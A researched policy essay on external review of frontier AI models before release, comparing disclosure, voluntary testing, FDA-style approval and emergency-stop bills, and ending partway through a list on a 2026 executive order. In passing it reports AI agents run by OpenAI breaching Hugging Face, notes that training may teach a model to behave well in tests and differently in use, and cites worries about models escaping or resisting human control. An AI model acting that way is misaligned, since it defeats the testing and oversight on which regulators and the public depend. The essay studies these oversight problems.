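# Review of frontier AI systems before release, and how far regulators can trust what developers disclose

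## What review before release means, and why regulators depend on developers

In a review before release, people outside the team that built a new AI model examine it while the company that owns it can still hold it back. The reviewers may be civil servants, government scientists, or private evaluators whom the company has invited. They review frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Governments have not settled who should carry out the reviews, whether a company may decline one, or whether anyone except the company should be able to stop a release. Whatever governments decide, reviewers will rely largely on the company for evidence.

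### Models, releases and documents

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition of frontier models as foundation models (models trained on broad data, which people can adapt to many tasks) so capable that they could have dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition needs the word "could" because a rule about testing has to apply before anyone knows what the model can do. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their wording was too loose for a regulator to use. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power, and covers both models and agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks in many steps with little human help). Legislators usually draw the line by the computing power used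 in training, by cost, or by the developer's revenue, which officials can establish before anyone tests the model.

The developer is the company that trains the model, and release means making the model available outside that company. A developer may keep the model on its own computers and let customers use it through a chatbot or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Or it may publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, for anyone to download. A model released this way is called an open-weight model.

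Internal use is anything a developer does with a model inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the model. A rule that applies only at release does not cover internal use, which is a significant gap. In summer 2026, agents run by OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later agreed to let outside assessors into its labs. One of them will examine models that include some OpenAI has not released, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

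A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that organisations adopt such documentation unevenly and that most do not systematically list how people might misuse their systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that its chatbot will not give a novice useful help with a pathogen because the model failed specific tests of laboratory knowledge, filters blocked requests for such help, and staff watch for whatever gets through. A critic can challenge each step of that argument, which is harder to do with a system card that lists results and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion.

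### Why the moment of release matters

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone who has downloaded a copy can train it further or remove its safeguards.

A hosted model is easier to correct, since the developer can withdraw it, tighten its filters or close accounts. But wide access means that more people try to misuse it, and Anderljung and colleagues counted the difficulty of preventing misuse after deployment as one of the field's basic problems. Withdrawing the model also disrupts other firms that have built it into their products.

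For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference wants tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, capability thresholds set in advance, and a way to roll the system back or shut it down. Rollback and shutdown are possible only while the developer still hosts the model, so safety with open weights depends almost entirely on testing before release. Even a good test can go out of date, because users find techniques that make a released model more capable than it was when reviewed. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments after release.

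### Five forms of review, from least to most compulsion

Proposals and existing arrangements take roughly five forms. They differ in what the developer hands over, what officials may do with it, and what happens when officials do nothing, which people tend to overlook.

1. Published reports. The developer publishes a system card or something like it, and officials can read it and, where a statute requires the report, penalise a missing or false one. If they do nothing, the model goes out on the developer's date.
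2. Notice to a regulator. The developer tells an authority that it is training or about to release a frontier model, usually with a summary of its tests, and the authority may ask questions or warn other agencies. If the authority stays silent, the release goes ahead.
3. Voluntary government testing. The developer lends government testers the model, and they may report what they find and suggest changes. The decision stays with the developer, so the release goes ahead even if the testers run out of time or never begin.
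4. Continuous supervision. The developer hands over regular reports and whatever internal documents officials ask for, and the officials may question staff, require changes or delay a launch. If they do not step in, the launch proceeds.
5. Approval before release, also called pre-clearance or licensing. The developer submits an application with its evidence of safety, and the authority may grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. If the authority does nothing, the model stays inside the company.

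An understaffed office lets every model through under the first four forms of review but delays every model under the fifth, approval, unless the statute treats a missed deadline as consent. Much of the disagreement over approval is about which of these failures is worse, and current bills differ in how close they come to requiring it.

Most of these options were under discussion by 2023. Anderljung and colleagues, who included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They discussed registration and reporting, a supervisory authority able to punish non-compliance, and licences to deploy or even develop frontier models. They also warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly to keep up with the technology.

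The fourth form, supervision, began in banking and is the least familiar outside it. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes a system in which the legislature would forbid some activity, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, except to companies that submit to supervision. Officials would have wide discretion over how to supervise those companies. They might begin by spreading good safety practice from one developer to another, and in an extreme case could revoke a licence. Supervisors could also see how developers use their models internally, which a check at release would miss.

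Three public bodies do most of the work that already exists.

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a Commerce Department unit that tests models under voluntary agreements. By October 2026 it had a new name, given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page of its parent institute.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body that tests leading systems before their public release.
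- The European Commission's *European AI Office* sits within the Commission and implements the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models.

Only the European body has formal powers over developers. It may evaluate models, request information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions, according to *Single Information Platform to support AI Act implementation*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. These powers put its role somewhere between notice and supervision.

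CAISI relies on developers' consent to test their models before release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that it has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering tests both before and after deployment. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. CAISI also assesses models from companies abroad, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on June 16, 2026. An assessment after release can warn a model's users, but it comes too late to affect the release.

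The scale ranks the five forms of review by compulsion, which is separate from how much the reviewers know. A licensing authority can refuse a release outright, but if it reads only the applicant's file, it may know less about the model than a supervisor who sits in on the company's meetings. How useful each form is depends on what its reviewers can find out.

### What the developer knows and an outsider does not

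The US government tests cars by crashing them into walls with dummies inside, which Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasts with the testing of AI. The government can buy a car to test, but it can't buy a copy of an unreleased frontier model, which exists only on computers the developer controls. Government testers need either the developer's permission or a law that compels access, and even then they have to take the developer's word for much of how the model was built.

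Economists call a gap of this sort an information asymmetry: one party to a dealing knows material facts that the other cannot readily discover. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describe its extent in similar terms. In practice it looks roughly like this:

| | What the developer has | What an outside tester usually gets |
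|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data sets, and the reasons for choosing them | Little or nothing |
| Failed tests | Every run, including those that staff repeated or dropped | The results that the developer shares |
| Internal incidents | Monitoring records, flagged behaviour, notes of interventions | What the developer chooses to report |
| Behaviour without safeguards | A version that does not refuse, with the filters off | The same version, if the developer supplies it |
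| Inner workings | Weights, internal signals and the means to retrain | Answers to queries, sometimes with the model's written reasoning |
| Time | The whole of development | Days, seldom more than a few weeks |

The time described in the last row can be very short. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

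Most outside testers have black-box access, which means they can put questions to the model and read its answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. A tester who asks five hundred times has about a 39 per cent chance of seeing that answer, and will more likely than not report no problem. Grey-box access would let the tester read some internal quantities, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and so estimate how likely a rare answer is without having to see one. White-box access would also let the tester inspect the model's internal activity and retrain it, for instance to check whether it has an ability that its refusals conceal. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, the dangerous capabilities that testers miss, and more time and context to reduce false alarms. The prospect of fewer false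 alarms gives developers some reason of their own to want better-informed testers.

AI agents are harder for outsiders to review. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check whether the agent booked the right flight, but a tester who looks only at that will miss a serious mistake made along the way. To catch such mistakes, the tester needs a record of every step.

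OpenAI's recent promise of access to four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, shows how much a developer could disclose if it wished to. ITPro reports that the access includes model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible. That covers nearly everything in the left-hand column above. OpenAI made the offer under political pressure and ties it to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact of September 2026. But Associated Press points out that the big companies can limit what such evaluators see and can dispense with their evaluations.

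Developers have legitimate reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, which are trade secrets, and one who holds a version that doesn't refuse requests could misuse it or have it stolen. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge these risks but think that technical controls and the safeguards auditors accept in other industries can probably contain them. They propose three levels of access and reserve the highest, white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as deployment decisions that depend on the evaluation. Any review that can stop a release seems to fit that description, but *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access of that depth as "currently highly limited".

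Even a developer that tells the regulator everything it knows may leave out the most important fact, because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, as Anderljung and colleagues stressed. Full disclosure, meaning that the developer hands over every material fact it knows, including bad results, addresses concealment but does not reveal dangers that neither the developer nor the regulator knows about.

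In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a commentary on Executive Order 14409, the US order on frontier AI, the Federation of American Scientists objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Much of the present debate is about how to replace that faith with evidence. Governments have to decide which form of review to adopt, how much power to attach to it, whether they can trust what developers disclose, and whether the law should reward a developer that reports bad news about its own model. Some of the possible harms are catastrophic, meaning mass death or injury or very large damage. For those, it remains an open question whether oversight that relies on disclosure is enough, even when the disclosure is honest.

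## Approval before release, and powers to stop one

People who want governments to approve AI models before release usually have the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked a congressional hearing in 2023 for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI". Others have proposed licences for training models, for deploying them, or for running the large data centres that train them. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) complained that this debate relied mostly on vague metaphors, and examined the conditions drug approval needs to work. They concluded that frontier AI probably did not yet meet those conditions, though it might later.

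### How approval works for a drug

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before doing something else, usually selling the product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. If the regulator cannot refuse, the system only requires reporting. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to send certain test results to the government, but they did not need its permission to release.

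1. Registration. The firm registers the molecule with the FDA before it tests it on people, so the agency knows that a trial exists before anyone knows the result.
2. Required experiments. After animal tests come Phase I trials, which look for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and then Phases II and III, which look at safety and effectiveness in patients. The regulator sees the results on about the same schedule as the firm, though in less detail.
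3. Submission. The firm sends in a very large dossier of trial results and manufacturing data.
4. Review and decision. The regulator reads the dossier, together with the label that the firm proposes, and authorises the drug or doesn't.
5. Later control. The regulator can order more trials, collect reports of harm, change the warnings, or take the drug off the market.

Most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments. The veto lets the agency dictate how firms run them, because a firm that needs particular results to get its product approved will test in the way the agency accepts. Regulators also tend to want more evidence than the firm would want for itself, so the firm tests more. Newer drugs earn more than old ones, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals and has good reason to behave well toward the agency. AI developers also depend on their newest products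 and would probably feel the same pressure.

In a 2007 mathematical model of approval regulation by Carpenter and Michael Ting, the firm starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does, but everyone can see every experiment. Later models have a similar structure. Carpenter and Ezell concede that this assumption simplifies even the drug business, where a company sometimes holds trial records that the regulator lacks. The assumption is much less realistic for frontier AI models, because a developer can run a test five times and report only the best run, and there is no register of trials where an outsider could see that four are missing.

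### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how much a missing result can matter. Suppose that 5 per cent of the models developers submit are dangerous. The tests catch 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the safe ones. Now suppose that developers start withholding bad runs, so that the tests catch only 40 per cent of the dangerous models. For 1,000 models, the results are:

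| | Developers report every run | Developers withhold bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped | 40 | 20 |
| Dangerous models passed | 10 | 30 |
| Safe models stopped | 95 | 95 |
| Safe models passed | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a passed model is dangerous | 10 in 865, about 1.2% | 30 in 885, about 3.4% |

(Withholding bad runs would probably reduce the number of safe models stopped as well. That hardly changes the bottom row: if the false flags fell by half, the chance would be 3.2 per cent.)

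A regulator weighing harms and benefits would approve a model when the chance that it is dangerous, multiplied by the harm it would then cause, is less than the benefit of releasing it now. Suppose the harm from a dangerous model is 50 times that benefit. If developers report all their runs, the expected harm from a model that passes is about 0.58 times the benefit, so the regulator should approve it. If they withhold runs, the expected harm is about 1.7 times the benefit, so the regulator should refuse. A regulator that doesn't know about the withheld runs will still approve such models, including 30 dangerous ones when it expected 10.

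Letting fewer dangerous models through usually means holding up more safe ones. A stricter test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but flags 30 per cent of safe ones would let 5 dangerous models through and hold up 285 safe ones. This test does better overall than the original if the harm from a dangerous model is 50 times the benefit of a safe one, but worse if the harm is only 20 times the benefit. So people who agree about how good the tests are can still disagree about how strict a test should be, because they disagree about how bad the harm would be.

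Honest developers also have a stake in whether the regulator can trust test results. Without tests, a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the expected harm is 2.5 times the benefit and the regulator should refuse every model. Only trustworthy tests make it reasonable to approve any. If the regulator comes to suspect that developers in general withhold bad runs, it should again refuse every model, including the 855 safe ones that passed. A developer might still withhold results because of what it expects to happen to it afterwards.

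### Where frontier models don't fit

The example assumed that the regulator knows what a "model" is, what "dangerous" means, and how common dangerous models are. Carpenter and Ezell doubted each of these assumptions.

A drug molecule stays the same from trial to trial, so a regulator can combine evidence from thousands of patients, but people keep modifying AI models. They fine-tune them (train them further for some purpose) or build them into software that gives them tools, and either can change the risks. It is unclear which changes create a new product that needs a new approval, and which other models are affected when one is found to be dangerous. The company that deploys a model may also not be the one that trained it. The deployer decides on some of the safeguards but may lack the information and expertise to test the model properly.

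The harms of AI are harder still to assess. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have established ways to measure this and estimate its probability. People can name some harms from AI but can't assign probabilities to them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and there are probably others that nobody has thought of. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, is biased towards the harms that testers have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training may also teach a model to behave well in tests and differently in use.

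The calculation above is much less reliable because it depends on the share of models that are dangerous, which nobody can currently estimate from data. With the same tests and full reporting, a model that passes has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being dangerous if the assumed share is 1 per cent, and about a 5.3 per cent chance if it is 20 per cent. The FDA, by contrast, can draw on decades of experience with past drugs.

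The risks from AI also spread differently from those of drugs. A drug that fails its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone, but thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and rivals can build something similar. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval would have to come before a large training run, well before release. They also expect risks from AI to cross borders, unlike a drug's side effects. Strict rules in one country lose much of their value if developers can move their work to a laxer one, so countries would need to agree on minimum rules much more than they have for medicines.

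Enforcement is patchy even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. This is a reason to worry about approving AI models early and relying on follow-up.

The worry about identifying the firms looks weaker now than it did in 2024. Carpenter and Ezell saw reasons to expect a few dominant developers, because computing costs were rising, but also thought that cheaper methods might let many small ones in. In July 2026 Rep. Scott Franklin described the firms his bill was aimed at as a "handful", in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Large training runs also need so much computing power that data centres may be able to detect those that developers don't report. The worry about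 measuring the harms remains, and Carpenter and Ezell thought it was perhaps the most important.

Carpenter and Ezell hoped that approval of AI systems could develop gradually, as it did for drugs. The US drug law of 1906 let officials inspect and remove medicines only once they were on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works became compulsory in 1962, after crises and advances in statistics and clinical trials. On this view, registration and reporting rules for AI are experiments that might later lead to an approval regime, once there are standard tests and agreed warning signs. Countries with lighter rules need not weaken regulation elsewhere. European drug regulation started out laxer than American regulation and became, in many observers' view, stricter. But Carpenter and Ezell recognised that this process took most of a century for drugs, and that the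 worst AI risks could materialise while regulators are still learning. That is a reason to start with stricter rules, even before anybody knows how to apply them well.

### A bill that would require review by the NSA

Among the bills now before Congress, the American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring approval before release. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced it on September 18, 2026 and introduced it on November 10 with Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, the Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials. Before releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests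 and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it once by another 30. After that the developer could generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government failed to finish the review in time, the developer could deploy anyway.

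That last provision treats a missed deadline as consent, so an overloaded NSA would let some models be released unexamined, which an agency with drug-style approval would not do. In the invented example, an unexamined model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, so releasing it makes sense only if the harm would be less than 20 times the benefit. For the weapons the bill is concerned with, the harm could well be greater.

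If silence meant refusal, an agency could keep a model off the market indefinitely without giving a reason or making a decision that anyone could challenge. The deadline protects developers against that and gives the NSA a strong reason to finish its review.

A time limit on review also gives a developer some reason to go slowly, because every day that the NSA spends waiting for documents, or searching a huge file for the one result that matters, is a day less for testing. If the review period starts when the developer first hands over the model, the developer benefits from delay. The Commerce Department could write its rules so that the period starts only once the file is complete, but officials would then have to judge completeness without knowing what the developer has left out.

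The bill would provide better evidence than a review of paperwork, because the NSA could run its own tests. Sixty days is also far longer than the few days government testers have sometimes had with a new model. But the developer would still be the source of information about how it trained the model and what its own tests found.

Sen. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing before Gottheimer and Lawler did. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, unveiled in autumn 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers whose systems passed a set threshold of computing power would have to take part before putting them on the market. The two bills would send models to very different agencies. The Energy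 Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, while the NSA specialises in codes and computer networks, so each would probably need help with the other's subject, and both with biology.

### China's filing system

China already has something close to an approval system. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Although this is legally a filing, officials can test the service and withhold registration, so in practice companies wait for registration before they launch. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

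It screens mainly for content. A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks. The first group covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. The others include discrimination, violations of privacy and intellectual property, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. At least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of the harmless ones, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

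The Chinese system shows that a government can run an approval process for hundreds of services. It is weaker evidence on whether approval would work for catastrophic risks. An unacceptable political answer is easy to recognise, and a tester who asks a few thousand questions will find plenty of them if they're there. Carpenter and Ezell thought approval depends on large samples and well-defined failures like these, and regulators can't collect a comparable sample of catastrophes. The rules also cover only services for the public, so a company that uses a model only internally doesn't need to file.

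### Stopping a release instead of permitting it

Other American proposals let the developer decide whether to release a model but give officials the power to intervene. The most detailed is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) introduced in the House with four colleagues on July 23. The details that follow come from the July text, and some may not survive because Trahan rewrote the bill in November.

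The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The finding could concern the model's development, deployment or use inside the company, so the power covers risks that a check at release would miss. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. "Imminent" means present or impending. The bill gives no probability at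 which a risk becomes material.

The Secretary can act in two stages, first with a provisional order and then with a final one. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before it is issued, unless there is no time. A final order needs a written finding that states its factual basis. To see how the deadlines fit together, suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0.

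- The developer has until day 10 to ask for an expedited hearing.
- The Secretary must rule within 30 days of that request, so by day 40 at the latest.
- The provisional order lapses on day 45, or 7 days after the ruling if that is sooner.
- The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is still in force, which in the slowest case leaves five days.
- A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time and no limit on the number of renewals.

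The Secretary can't get around the 45-day limit by issuing a second provisional order on the same facts. An order can also apply only to certain users or uses, or only while a particular safeguard is missing, so a developer might keep a model on sale while shutting off the part that worries officials.

The developer's first appeal is to the department that issued the order. The Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order at the hearing, as Rep. Trahan's office (2026) stresses in its summary of the bill, but also decides the outcome. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one has followed it, unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. Once the order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order normally stays in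 force during the case. A company could therefore lose the use of its main product for about six weeks before any judge looks at the reasons. Ignoring the order would bring civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

Critics of approval worry about officials having too much discretion, and this power gives the Secretary a lot of it. The Secretary must consult an Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. Before making a finding, the Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the Secretary has published, but if there are none, no assessment is required. This creates an odd incentive not to publish methods.

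However, the bill would bar all other federal officials, including the President, from using any other route to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue an official who tried. A formal procedure might be quite valuable to companies that now face informal pressure from the White House.

Set side by side, the two House bills differ mainly in who has to act first.

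| | American AI Security Act | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Every release of a covered model, and every substantial modification | A determination that a particular model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | The NSA, under rules from the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce |
| On what evidence | The NSA's access to the model, plus the developer's information on training, tests and deployment | A preliminary determination at first, then a written factual finding |
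| How fast | 30 days, or 60 with an extension | At once, for up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| If officials do nothing | The developer may deploy once the deadline passes | The developer may deploy whenever it likes |

The American AI Security Act requires the developer to submit its model and documents to the government, while the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to have a reason for concern before acting. The rest of the FRONTIER Act would supply some reasons by requiring developers to report serious incidents and the largest developers to admit licensed outside assessors. But the Secretary can't make a finding about a dangerous capability without knowing about it. In the invented example, the 30 dangerous models that passed because their developers withheld bad runs would look the same to the Commerce Department as the 855 safe ones.

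Both bills depend on someone deciding when a changed model needs new scrutiny, which was the first problem Carpenter and Ezell identified. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as publishing its weights or adding a feature, "that necessitates for such model an assessment of catastrophic risk". This is nearly circular, because the need for an assessment is part of the definition used to decide whether one is needed. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write a more useful definition.

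The AI Kill Switch Act is a simpler version of the power to stop. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, unveiled it in July 2026, two days after the news of OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face breach. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In a statement from his office, Lieu also pointed to recent White House restrictions on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and argued that powerful systems might resist human control. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would give a federal judge a role and write thresholds of harm into the law. A judge has less reason than a member of the President's cabinet to favour or punish a particular company, though a court would need experts to explain the evidence.

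Such orders can do little about weights that have already been published. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the original model's outputs. It wouldn't bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights. Officials would therefore have to act before release, and they would need to know by then what the model can do. This is the best argument for requiring developers to submit open-weight models for testing, even if hosted models get lighter treatment.

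### Whether vetting should be compulsory

An executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that administration officials had considered a mandatory regime on the FDA model after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them in April with its skill at cyberattacks.

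According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues for compulsory testing because voluntary testing can't substitute for national security oversight, and private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to take the government's place. The point about clearances is stronger for some risks than for others. A tester may need knowledge that the government keeps secret to judge whether a model's advice on a radiological weapon would work, but plenty of people outside government have the skill to judge whether a model can break into ordinary company networks. The need for clearances also doesn't mean that testing must be compulsory, since cleared officials can test a model whose developer volunteers it. Compulsion would extend testing to developers that would rather not volunteer, whose models may need it most.

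Libertarian critics reply that other tools can replace approval. Carpenter and Ezell list the usual ones: self-regulation, intellectual property law, duties of care, and lawsuits by people who have been harmed. They respond that many industries, including medicine, use approval alongside such tools, so the question is how to combine them. Lawsuits offer weak protection against the largest harms, since a company can't pay out more than it owns.

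Delay is a more serious objection. The bill would hold up every covered model, including the safe ones, for as long as the review took, although New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes Gottheimer as saying that it "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". In the invented example, 950 models would be delayed to catch 40. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm, which nobody can measure well, and on how often developers would have to go through review. A month's wait once a year would matter little, but a month's wait for every new version could leave customers always using the previous one, even when it has a flaw that the developer has already fixed.

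Compulsory testing could also favour the biggest companies, because small developers have less money for testing and reporting. Carpenter and Ezell suspect, though they admit there is no proof, that approval may only be feasible in an industry with few firms. By making it harder to start a new firm, an approval regime might also keep the number of firms small. High thresholds reduce the problem. The FRONTIER Act requires outside assessments by licensed organisations only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years, which excludes nearly all developers.

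The objections are strongest for foreign models. A company abroad can publish its weights without the NSA's agreement, and Americans can download them. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese-developed open-weight models off government devices and bar agencies from buying software that relies on them, but private companies and criminals could still use them. As long as the most dangerous capabilities appear first in models from American companies, a domestic review gives defenders some warning. If a foreign developer caught up, delaying American models would help much less.

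### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these bills by the beginning of December. The American AI Security Act, introduced three weeks earlier, was with the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. The FRONTIER Act was also with Energy and Commerce. Obernolte told Saxena in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined package could reach the House floor in December (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

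The largest obstacle to the FRONTIER Act may be its limits on state laws. The Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Saxena reports that the part of the draft overriding state laws on how companies build AI models drew the most opposition. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress cut back that part. The FRONTIER Act would also override some state laws. It would stop states from imposing new disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers about catastrophic risk, and from requiring "approval as a condition of" releasing a model. The July text would therefore rule out state approval regimes without creating a federal one.

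The midterm elections have changed who in Congress will decide. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. From January, Gottheimer, Lieu and Trahan will be in the majority, with Obernolte and Lawler in the minority. It is unclear how the Democrats will use their majority. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take business away from their own committees. Any bill that hasn't become law when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

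## Voluntary government testing and informal control of releases

Until Congress passes a bill of this kind, American officials can test a frontier model before release only if its developer agrees, but they have still controlled releases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI released its next model only to customers the government had approved, as White House offices had requested.

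### What the testing agreements provide

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024 and have since been renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. The original two agreements provided for government access to each company's major new models before and after public release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that they made no provision for telling the public about the tests. They also didn't cover every frontier developer, and Meta was still missing after the three additions.

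Under the May agreements, a developer may give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026). Testers can use this version to measure what the model could do for someone who stole it or got around its refusals. To measure how hard the safeguards are to get around, they also need the version customers will use.

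CAISI has reported more than 40 evaluations, but that total doesn't measure how thorough they were. A few days of questioning a model and a month of testing one without safeguards could each count as one evaluation.

CAISI can't require a developer to hand over a model, provide a version without safeguards, share its own test results, or delay a release until CAISI finishes testing. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that officials have no statutory power to compel access unless they invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence.

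UK AISI also needs developers' consent to test their models, and developers decide how long it gets. It seems to have had longer with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, than the few days it got with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists UK AISI among the groups that attacked the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, along with the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. Together they spent thousands of hours on this, but Anthropic didn't say how many of those hours were UK AISI's.

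### Executive Order 14409

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models in May 2026 but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), but the version he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

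The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure.

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
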